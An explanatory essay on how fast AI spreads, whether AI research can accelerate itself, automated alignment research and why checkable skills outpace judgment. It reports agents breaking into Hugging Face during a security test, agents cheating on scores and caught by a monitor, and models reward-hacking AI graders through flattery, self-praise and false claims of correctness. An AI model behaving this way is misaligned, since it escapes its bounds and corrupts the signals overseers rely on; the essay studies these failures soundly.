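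Each stage takes time for a different reason. Developers often need experience from real use to make a product reliable, which is one reason self-driving cars took decades. Users need time to learn new habits. Organisations may have to rebuild their work around a technology before they gain much from it. Factory owners had electricity for decades before productivity clearly rose, because they first had to redesign their factories around electric motors. Collective decisions can take longest, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology. A better model removes few of these obstacles, and they think this would be true even of AI that improved its own design. On their view, benefits and harms come from deployment, so governments have many opportunities to intervene between an invention and its effects.

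They argue that *e* in the inequality above is large. Slow institutions can even make it larger. If a hospital can't use a diagnostic system until a regulator approves it, a slow regulator delays the technology along with the law. This happens only where people need permission first, and for most software they don't.

Figures on AI at work support them. Narayanan gives an estimate that 40% of US adults use generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He puts the resulting rise in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which is what would follow if AI saved a quarter of those hours. The share of firms telling the US Census Bureau that they use AI recently rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, it would take nearly five years to reach half of all firms. The UN panel cites Danish data that show almost no effect of AI on employment, hours or wages,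 though young Americans in exposed occupations have fared worse.

Five years is about how long the AI Act took to reach its enforcement powers, so even at this pace institutions have enough time only if they start early. The straight line may underestimate how fast AI will spread, because new technologies often spread slowly at first and then quickly. It may also overstate how much firms use AI, because a firm that says it uses AI may have only a few employees who draft emails with it.

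### Harms that don't wait for wide adoption

Individuals have adopted AI much faster than firms have reorganised around it. The World Wide Web took about 15 years to bring the internet to a billion users. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and by July 2026, less than four years after its launch, more than a billion people used conversational AI every week, according to the UN panel. Few of them had to reorganise anything or get a regulator's approval first.

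This kind of use is enough to cause some harms. The panel reports that at least 24% of US adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship, well before any agreement on safety rules. It links chatbots that flatter users and confirm their beliefs to severe mental health incidents, including deaths. Courts have yet to settle many of the claims about individual deaths, and a billion users will include many people who were already in distress. But a company can reach millions of vulnerable people with such a product within months, and slow adoption in factories and hospitals doesn't protect them.

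Other harms can occur even if very few people use AI. The panel cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. A classmate with an app can make one, whether or not most firms use AI.

OpenAI's agents carried out the break-in at Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own security tests, with no customers involved. This counts against the claim that the risks come from deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that letting an agent reach the internet is already a form of deployment, and that better isolation would have stopped the break-in. They argue that people can keep control of AI systems without first making sure that the systems have the right goals, which may well be true of this incident. But then the safeguard that matters is inside a developer's own systems, and slow adoption in the rest of the economy doesn't give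 anyone extra time to build it.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's social effects are hard to predict, noting that AI companions and the harms of flattering chatbots surprised most observers. They conclude that governments will have to react nimbly to effects nobody foresaw, and they call the policy that makes this possible "resilience". Collingridge reached a similar view in 1980, advising decision-makers to prefer options whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply. For instance, a government that uses AI to decide benefit claims could keep enough trained staff to decide them by hand again. But it would have to pay those staff every year, and a finance ministry might see cutting their salaries as the main reason to buy the system.

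## AI that speeds up AI research

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1966) imagined a machine that could far surpass anyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He opened the paper by arguing for such a machine, claiming that human survival depends on building it early.

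In recursive acceleration, a milder version of the same idea, AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, even if people still direct much of the work. MacAskill and Moorhouse's compressed century does not depend on this loop. But if the loop is strong, power could grow faster than they expect, and its growth rate could keep rising.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains why Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. Even if a machine can design a better successor, each improvement may take longer than the last, because the remaining ideas are harder to find or because research also needs something the machine can't supply.

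### How strong the loop has to be

Cunningham and colleagues measure the level of AI software, *A*, by how little computation developers need to train a model of a given ability. When *A* doubles, half the computation gives the same result. They report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

Let *R* be all the research effort that has gone into AI software so far. A simple model of the loop, with suitable units, is

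A = R^r

dR/dt = A

Here *r* measures how much research increases *A*, since doubling *R* multiplies *A* by 2^r. The equation for dR/dt describes a company in which AI does all the research, using a fixed stock of chips. If its software becomes twice as good, the company does twice as much research each month.

To double *A*, the company has to multiply *R* by 2^(1/r). If *r* is 1.2, each doubling therefore takes 1.78 times as much new research as the one before. But the AI now works twice as fast, so the doubling takes 1.78/2, or 0.89, times as long. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much new research and therefore 1.35 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^((1 − r)/r) times as long as the one before.

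| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16 months | 22 months | 53 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 6 years |

Progress speeds up when *r* is above one and slows down when it is below. The formula can't hold forever, because with *r* at 1.2, *A* would double infinitely many times within about nine years. As software approaches the best that is possible, *r* has to fall.

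### Estimates of r

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued from past software progress that if AI automated AI research, the resulting feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In a later paper, also for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Tom Houlden let *r*, the measure of returns to software research, range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. That range includes both feedback that soon fades and feedback that accelerates progress sharply.

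Cunningham and colleagues show that, under steady growth, *r* equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Published estimates of efficiency growth include 2.5-fold, 3-fold, 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year. They differ partly because some cover only pre-training. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. If research effort as a whole tripled each year, *r* would be 0.8 on the lowest efficiency estimate, 1.0 and 1.1 on the middle two, and 2.1 on the highest.

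Critics of the idea often point out that AI research is getting harder. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has required more resources than the last and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. But progress can still speed up if AI gets better at research faster than research gets harder, as it does in the table's bottom row, where each doubling takes 78% more research than the last.

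A more serious difficulty is that AI researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for thinking. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computation on experiments and 10% on the final training of its models. Better software may not make up for a shortage of experiments. Suppose that doubling *A* multiplies the pace of research by only 2^m, where *m* is less than one. The loop then speeds up only if *r* × *m* is greater than one. With *r* at 1.2, *m* would have to exceed 0.83. If *m* were one half, successive doublings would take 12, 15 and 19 months, so the loop would slow down even though *r* is above one.

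Nobody has a good estimate of *m*. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well researchers' labour can replace experiments, using changes in the relative price of the two. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated the strength of the whole loop directly, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents appeared, the gain has been around 9% per point, though it has been rising. The loop would therefore have to become about two-thirds stronger to sustain acceleration. The 9% estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, who may overestimate that help.

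Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He agrees with Cunningham and colleagues that it was too weak in September 2026, but they disagree widely about how much stronger it had to be. A loop that needs a two-thirds improvement might become self-sustaining within a few generations of models.

Even a loop that passes the threshold may stay above it only briefly. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will improve some parts of training much more than others. If two steps in training use equal amounts of computation and AI can improve only one, then even eliminating that step's computation would make training only twice as efficient. Progress would then stall until AI or people could improve the other step.

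### How much AI contributes inside AI companies

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its software in May 2026. This is weak evidence of a feedback loop in AI research, since AI may write most of the routine code while people make the discoveries. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is more informative. It uses the company's own models to rate how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. By this measure, the share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Naam notes that on Anthropic's chart AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks but completes none of them autonomously.

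OpenAI's records of research tasks also show that AI still depends on people. According to Naam, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help on only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He argues that to do research without people, AI would have to complete many such tasks in sequence, over projects that take people weeks or months. If an agent had a separate 14% chance of failing for every 15 minutes the work would take a person, it would complete a four-hour task about 9% of the time and an eight-hour task less than 1% of the time. OpenAI's agents did better than this on tasks of that length, so failures don't accumulate that quickly, perhaps because agents correct some of their own mistakes. But they are still far from running a research programme alone.

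AI can speed up research without replacing researchers, and there is now outside evidence that it does. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for the true figure as 1.3 to 3 times.

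Most of this estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the tests, and that the figure falls to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models. METR also warns that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, and that its index covers tasks whose results are easy to check.

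METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the speedup, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. This estimate is much less certain than the acceleration itself, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI.

The company's employees gave far higher figures in informal polls, where they said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company as a whole would speed up much less. If half of a project's time was spent waiting for experiments and people did the rest of the work 12 times as fast, the whole project would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

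Part of the evidence comes from models that the public can't use. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more when it released Opus 5.5 in September, and at about 1.7 times when it released a later Haiku model. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. At least for Anthropic, this weakens one of Naam's arguments from September, that there was no sign yet of faster progress.

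A doubling of pace doesn't show that *r* is above one, or that progress will keep accelerating. Anthropic kept adding computing power throughout the period, which a self-sustaining loop wouldn't need in order to accelerate. A useful new tool also speeds researchers up for a while, even if each later improvement helps them less. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

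Outsiders can't easily judge for themselves, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check but says the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. His reason is serious, but it also means that the more dangerous it becomes for AI to speed up AI research, the stronger the case for hiding how this works from the people who might have to govern it.

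Anthropic, too, may have passed a warning point it had set for itself without recognising it at the time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but suggests that they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Why the loop may favour power over wisdom

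Better AI software can speed up further AI research. When a company trains a model that writes better training code, it can put thousands of copies to work on the next model almost at once. People and institutions have no feedback loop this fast. Better judgment can improve schools and governments, which can then improve judgment further, but each round takes years and much of it depends on human time.

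This would matter even if research improved wisdom as readily as it improves software. Suppose both follow A = R^r with *r* at 1.2, but AI does the software research while people work on wisdom at a constant pace. If the first doubling takes 12 months in each case, the next two take 10.7 and 9.5 months for software, and 21 and 38 months for wisdom. Each doubling needs more research than the last, by the same factor in both cases, but only the software research speeds up, because better software makes the AI a faster researcher. AI would help with some of the work on wisdom, so the real difference would be smaller.

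Revenue strengthens the feedback loop that makes AI more powerful. A more capable model brings in money, which pays for more chips, which help to train an even more capable model. Cunningham and colleagues think this is clearly happening already within AI companies, even though AI has yet to have a large effect on the wider economy.

However, the loop directly improves AI software rather than power in general. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which produce economic value. The loop needs only the narrow kind, so AI could rapidly become better at improving AI without becoming much better at medicine, manufacturing or war. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, similarly doubts the common assumption that AI will surpass people in every field soon after AI research is automated. He observes that the industry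 once aimed at general intelligence but has turned towards coding and AI research.

So the loop could be strong and still add less to human power than Good imagined. But narrow progress would probably spread beyond AI laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues think it might extend to programming and many parts of mathematics. Banks, hospitals and armies run on software, so an AI that is much better at programming would give people a good deal of power to build and break things. Its skills might later spread to tasks that are harder to check, including some that could help people make decisions, but people would still have to take the advice and agree on what to do.

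### Using the loop for safety research

Companies could direct the same loop at making AI safer. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They used ten known alignment failures, or ways that AI models don't behave as people intend, including deception, flattery, making claims that a source doesn't support, and hiding uncertainty.

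For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents shared their scores and code, then repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

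The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests for each fault using the geometric mean, which multiplies the results together and takes the appropriate root. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on a third therefore scored zero, while an ordinary average would have given it one third. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

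The agents improved the scores on all ten faults. For each fault, the best method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and it still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In most cases, it also made the fault less common in longer conversations where an AI auditor tried to provoke that fault.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each to devise a method. The researchers submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method did better on all seven. The agents overtook the best human idea after about six hours on average. They cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.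 More surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

In another test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. This is closer to what the safety loop would need, since each generation of AI would have to help align a more capable one. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% in the audits, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, and the audits covered only the same ten faults.

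These results show that AI can do useful safety research now, when people have already identified a fault and built good tests for it. The results depend heavily on those tests. When Chen and colleagues gave the agents only one test to improve on, the gains did not carry over to other situations. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of their 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. A monitor caught these cases, and none of them became a reported result. A more capable agent that was trying to avoid detection might be much harder to catch.

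Some faults would also take much longer to test for. With half-hour training runs, an agent can try at most 96 methods in 48 hours. If a fault appeared only after the AI being tested had worked on its own for two days, 48 hours would allow only one attempt. Running more agents at once would help, but it would cost more and leave each agent with fewer earlier results to learn from. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

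The method can't be used on a fault until someone notices it, and it is hard to apply where people can't tell a good answer from a persuasive bad one. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Aleksandr Bowkis and others that automated research is especially risky in such cases, because people may misjudge the work and let its errors through.

Some of the successful work could help wisdom as well as safety, because a model that flatters people less and admits when it is unsure is a better adviser. But Chen and colleagues were able to train for these qualities because people had already agreed that they were good and written tests for them. No comparable test exists for whether a company should release a dangerous model or how much risk it may impose on everyone else. An agent can't improve its score on those questions until people have decided what counts as a good answer.

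## Why skills that can be checked improve faster than judgment

AI models have become very good at work that a computer can mark, such as mathematics and programming. Developers can train models on such work using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. A task is verifiable if people can check its result easily and reliably. Judgment is skill at questions whose answers nobody can check easily or soon, such as strategy, ethics and the choice of a research direction. If training improves verifiable skills much faster than judgment, AI will tend to add more to power than to wisdom, even if the companies that train it want to improve both.

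### How automatic checks train a model

Suppose a developer trains a model on a mathematics problem with a known answer. The model writes 16 attempts, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, then compares the attempts with one another by calculating

A = (R − μ) / σ

where R is an attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all 16 rewards. If four attempts are right, A is about 1.7 for each of them and about −0.6 for each wrong one. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Over many thousands of problems, the model learns methods that lead to right answers, including some that nobody showed it.

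The model learns only from differences in reward between its attempts. If all 16 attempts get the same reward, as happens when a checker gives full marks to everything, the model learns nothing from them.

Now suppose the model advises a government on whether to sign an arms control treaty. The consequences may take decades to appear and will also depend on elections and wars unrelated to the advice. Even then, historians may disagree about whether signing was wise. The government can't repeat the decision 16 times and compare the results. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues that verifiability is now the best predictor of what AI can learn to do extremely well, because it determines how much a model can practise. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he adds that the model must be able to start again, make many attempts and receive a reward for good ones. Treaty advice meets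 none of these conditions, whereas a program with tests meets all of them.

### Getting what people can measure

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described the problem in *What failure looks like* (2019), before developers trained language models in this way. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many methods and see which ones work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to make people feel certain than to increase their knowledge. Christiano thought machine learning would increase the advantage that measurable goals already had, because computers can search through far more strategies than people can. Human reasoning about what kind of future to create would slowly lose influence to systems that pursue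 measurable goals such as profit.

Christiano was describing what might happen if people failed at intent alignment, which means getting AI systems to try to do what their users want. In the discussion below the essay, he said he thought people would more likely than not solve this well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman objected there that the slow decline would not last long anyway, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as manipulative news feeds. That would work if people could tell better-aligned AI from AI that only seems better aligned, which is itself hard to check.

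In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei explains the differences between tasks by comparing how hard they are to solve with how hard they are to check. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but checking a solution is trivial. For other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, checking takes as long as solving. Some answers are far easier to propose than to check. Anyone can recommend a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it was good for people would take years. Arguments about ethics are often hard to check because an argument holds only if no good objection defeats it. Whoever checks it has to search for objections, much as a chess player must consider the replies to a move before calling it the best.

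Jason Wei proposes a "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Training is easiest when people agree on what a good answer is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and answers can be ranked rather than just passed or failed. People can improve some of these conditions in advance by writing thorough tests for a program or an answer key for an exam, which make every later attempt easy to check.

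He finds the law plausible because most benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, are easy to check and AI has since solved them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as he notes, a benchmark that is hard to mark would be unlikely to become popular. Researchers therefore have few measurements of how quickly AI's judgment is improving, and it could improve a good deal without appearing in the usual charts of AI progress.

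### What a noisy grader costs

Many tasks lie between a proof and a treaty, because people can check the answers but make mistakes. Suppose a model writes *n* answers to a question and a grader chooses the one with the highest score. Suppose also that the answers' true quality and the grader's scores both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the correlation between them is *c*. An answer with a score of *s* then has an expected quality of *cs*. Since the chosen answer has the highest of the *n* scores, its expected quality is

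gain = c × M(n)

where M(n) is the expected maximum of *n* draws from the distribution. The table gives the gain over an average answer, in standard deviations of quality.

| Attempts | Perfect grader (*c* = 1) | Noisy grader (*c* = 0.3) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.76 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.16 | 2.70 |

As a company pays for more attempts, the gain on the checkable task, which has a perfect grader, stays 3.3 times the gain on the task with a noisy grader, so the difference between the two gains grows. Cheaper computing power therefore widens the gap if people measure it as a difference, but not if they measure it as a ratio.

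Making more attempts does little to make up for a noisy grader. Matching the perfect grader's gain from 100 attempts would require an answer that the noisy grader scored 8.4 standard deviations above average, and finding one would take more than ten quadrillion attempts. Doubling *c* to 0.6 would double the gain from the same number of attempts.

Even expert graders are inconsistent. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. About half of the variation in review scores was subjective. If the other half reflected true quality, the correlation between score and quality was about 0.71 (the square root of one half). Scores that accurate would be useful, but the reviewers are specialists who may spend hours on each paper, and training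 a model may require scores for millions of answers. Reviewers would probably agree less about a treaty than about a paper in their own field.

The example also assumes that *c* stays the same. In training, the model keeps adjusting to the grader and may learn to write answers that score well without being good, which lowers the correlation. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes how people can use a metric so heavily that further optimisation becomes useless or harmful. In the harmful case, extra training would make the answers worse while the scores kept rising.

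### Why companies automate science before philosophy

Companies would have reasons to put other skills first even if judgment were as easy to train. Economists distinguish information a court could confirm from information it could not. Overcoming Bias' *What Info Is Verifiable?* gives the example that people can insure against rain but not against discouragement, because a court can enforce a contract that depends on rain. Likewise, a customer can agree to pay for software only if it passes certain tests, but can hardly agree to pay for advice only if it proves wise.

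Technical discoveries are also easier to profit from than answers to moral questions. A company that finds a new drug can patent it and charge for every dose. If its AI worked out how much weight people should give to the interests of future generations, anyone could use the argument for free. The argument might benefit humanity more than the drug would, but the company would receive almost none of that benefit.

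Some commercial incentives do favour philosophy. If hospitals refused to buy an AI system until somebody had settled how it should weigh one patient's risk against another's, developers would have a reason to work on the question. But they would only need an answer that hospitals and regulators accepted, and might stop there even if it was wrong.

People already pay lawyers, consultants and executives a great deal for judgment, so developers will surely try to sell it. But clients often can't tell whether advice was good, even afterwards, and may choose an adviser who sounds convincing. Training a model on their approval can produce flattery. In a podcast for Forethought, Wei Dai and Fin Moorhouse discussed whether AI's philosophical and strategic competence will inevitably lag dangerously behind its abilities in coding, mathematics and science. Commercial incentives alone don't make this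 inevitable, because governments and charities could pay for work that the market neglects, as they do for much basic research. They would have to spend heavily to match what companies spend on coding.

### An experiment that needed both kinds of skill

Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents a job that called for both engineering and judgment. They took the central questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The first paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The second was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike what it has seen before. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing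 for the conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faults on rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. This surprised the experts Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand. Of the 11 who answered, 9 expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

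The papers scored 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Both reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones. But the agents abandoned promising hypotheses when small, weak experiments failed, then drew large conclusions from those failures. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and, with 110 hours left, never returned to any of them or tried a new one. Both finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

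This fits the idea that AI is better at what it can check. An agent can see at once whether a program runs, but it can't check on the computer whether a hypothesis deserved a better test. The research was also harder than the engineering, though, which could explain some of the difference in performance. Many capable people would fail to write an acceptable NeurIPS paper in six days. Difficulty alone doesn't explain as well why an agent would stop with money and time left, which a struggling human researcher would be unlikely to do.

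Two papers are also a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Several members of the core team, including Narayanan and Kapoor, were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the study's design and interpretation. But the team published the reviews so that others could check them, and repeated one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in different software. That agent used more realistic data but still ran weak experiments and made no new contribution.

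AI is also weak at some skills that are easy to check, so verifiability doesn't explain all of its weaknesses. Kirgis and colleagues mention SimpleBench, a multiple-choice test of trick questions that language models had still not mastered, although a computer can mark it instantly. They also cite an experiment in which leading models kept notes on a complex board game and played no better after 30 attempts, even though the game has a clear result they could have learned from. A skill that is easy to check is easier to train, but developers still have to train it, and some checkable skills may be hard to learn anyway.

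The experiment also gives some reason for hope. The agents repeatedly sent their drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and noticed many of the faults that the human experts later found. If AI can recognise good research better than it can produce it, developers could use the reviewer's scores to train better AI researchers. But both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the reviewer could recognise a good one. A reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts, and its scores would be useless for training. The agents also made poor use of the criticism. They mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats, and gave too much weight to a more lenient AI tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

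### Training with rubrics and AI graders

Developers have already begun to train models on tasks without automatic checks. A common method is to write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and have another AI model decide which ones an answer meets. The reward is

R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

where sₖ is 1 if the answer meets criterion *k* and 0 if it doesn't, and wₖ is the weight of that criterion. A medical answer might get credit for advising the patient to call an ambulance, and a little more for clear language.

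Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used this method to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in medicine and science. A stronger model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question, usually with access to a reference answer. Training with rubrics raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of 5,000 medical conversations, and by 7% on a multiple-choice science test, compared with training on a single rating from 1 to 10. These gains are relative, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 20 to about 26. Gunjal and colleagues also trained models on part of HealthBench and tested them on the rest.

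| How the grader scored answers during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| A rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| A rating from 1 to 10, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubrics, made without reference answers | 32.0% |
| AI-written rubrics, made with reference answers | 35.9% |
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |

Rubrics clearly helped, and AI wrote them about as well as people did when it could see a good answer. When it couldn't, its rubrics were barely better than a simple rating with a reference answer. A rubric seems to work largely by spreading knowledge somebody already has. Doctors can usually say what a good reply to a patient with chest pain contains, but nobody has a reference answer for how to govern a new kind of weapon.

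The HealthBench figures may also overstate the method's benefit. Gunjal and colleagues used the same AI model, GPT-4o-mini, as the grader in training and in their main evaluation. If the trained model had learned to exploit that grader's mistakes, its test score would have risen too. The multiple-choice results don't have this weakness, and the gain there was much smaller.

Later work showed that models learn to exploit GPT-4o-mini. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used it as the grader to train a model on medical rubrics. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both graders' scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing to 72%. In science, the stronger grader's score fell by more than 21 points from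 its peak. A grader that was merely stricter would have given lower scores throughout, so the opposite movements suggest that the model was learning to raise GPT-4o-mini's scores at the expense of quality.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied how graders give credit wrongly during training. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit and used three leading models to check whether the answers met them. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the share of these new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. In about a third of the wrong credits, the answer met only part of the criterion, as it would if it named a drug but omitted the required dose. In most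 of the others, the grader credited something the answer had only implied, or accepted something on the right topic that didn't meet the criterion.

Other models found cruder tricks. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes answers that earned high scores by claiming to be correct. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and unnecessary length among the ways models exploit AI graders. None of these tricks would help code get past a compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run.

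Better graders reduce the problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues used a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, in training, the share of credits it gave wrongly stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise over time. But three leading models judged the trained model's answers better when they used the rubric, and the untrained model's answers better when they didn't. The trained model's answers covered more points but became less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics rewarded including information and did too little to penalize errors, so even a grader that applied them perfectly would have encouraged these worse answers.

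Yang and colleagues tried leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the model couldn't rely on satisfying the same ones every time. This raised the scores that the stronger grader gave late in training by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. The best score a model reached during training hardly changed, so the method mainly slowed the later decline in quality.

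Developers can also stop training before quality declines. They can stop when a stronger grader's score peaks, though Yang and colleagues used their stronger grader only occasionally because it cost 20 times as much. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside grader. They had the model write answers while it could see the rubric, then measured how likely the model was to write the same answers without the rubric. This measure peaked within 100 training steps of the point where the three leading models gave their highest scores.

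These safeguards are easiest to test on small models, because much more capable models can be used to detect errors. A developer training the most capable model in the world has no stronger model to check it with. The developer can still use several graders, human experts and checks on individual facts, and recognising a bad answer may take less ability than writing a good one. But on questions where experts disagree, the developer may not find out that its graders have been rewarding the wrong answers.

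### Whether checkable skills carry over to judgment

Judgment may not need its own checks if it improves along with other skills. A model that learns to find gaps in proofs might also find gaps in an argument for a war. Models also learn a good deal about human judgment during pre-training, before any grader is involved, from histories, court decisions and philosophical debates.

Some results support this. Kirgis and colleagues' agents reviewed earlier research more thoroughly and wrote much better with extended reasoning than without it. Extended reasoning is step-by-step thinking that developers improve largely through training on checkable problems. Gunjal and colleagues found that skills also carried over in the opposite direction, with training on rubrics improving answers to multiple-choice questions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on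 rubrics, describes work in which combining automatic checks with rubrics produced better results than using either alone.

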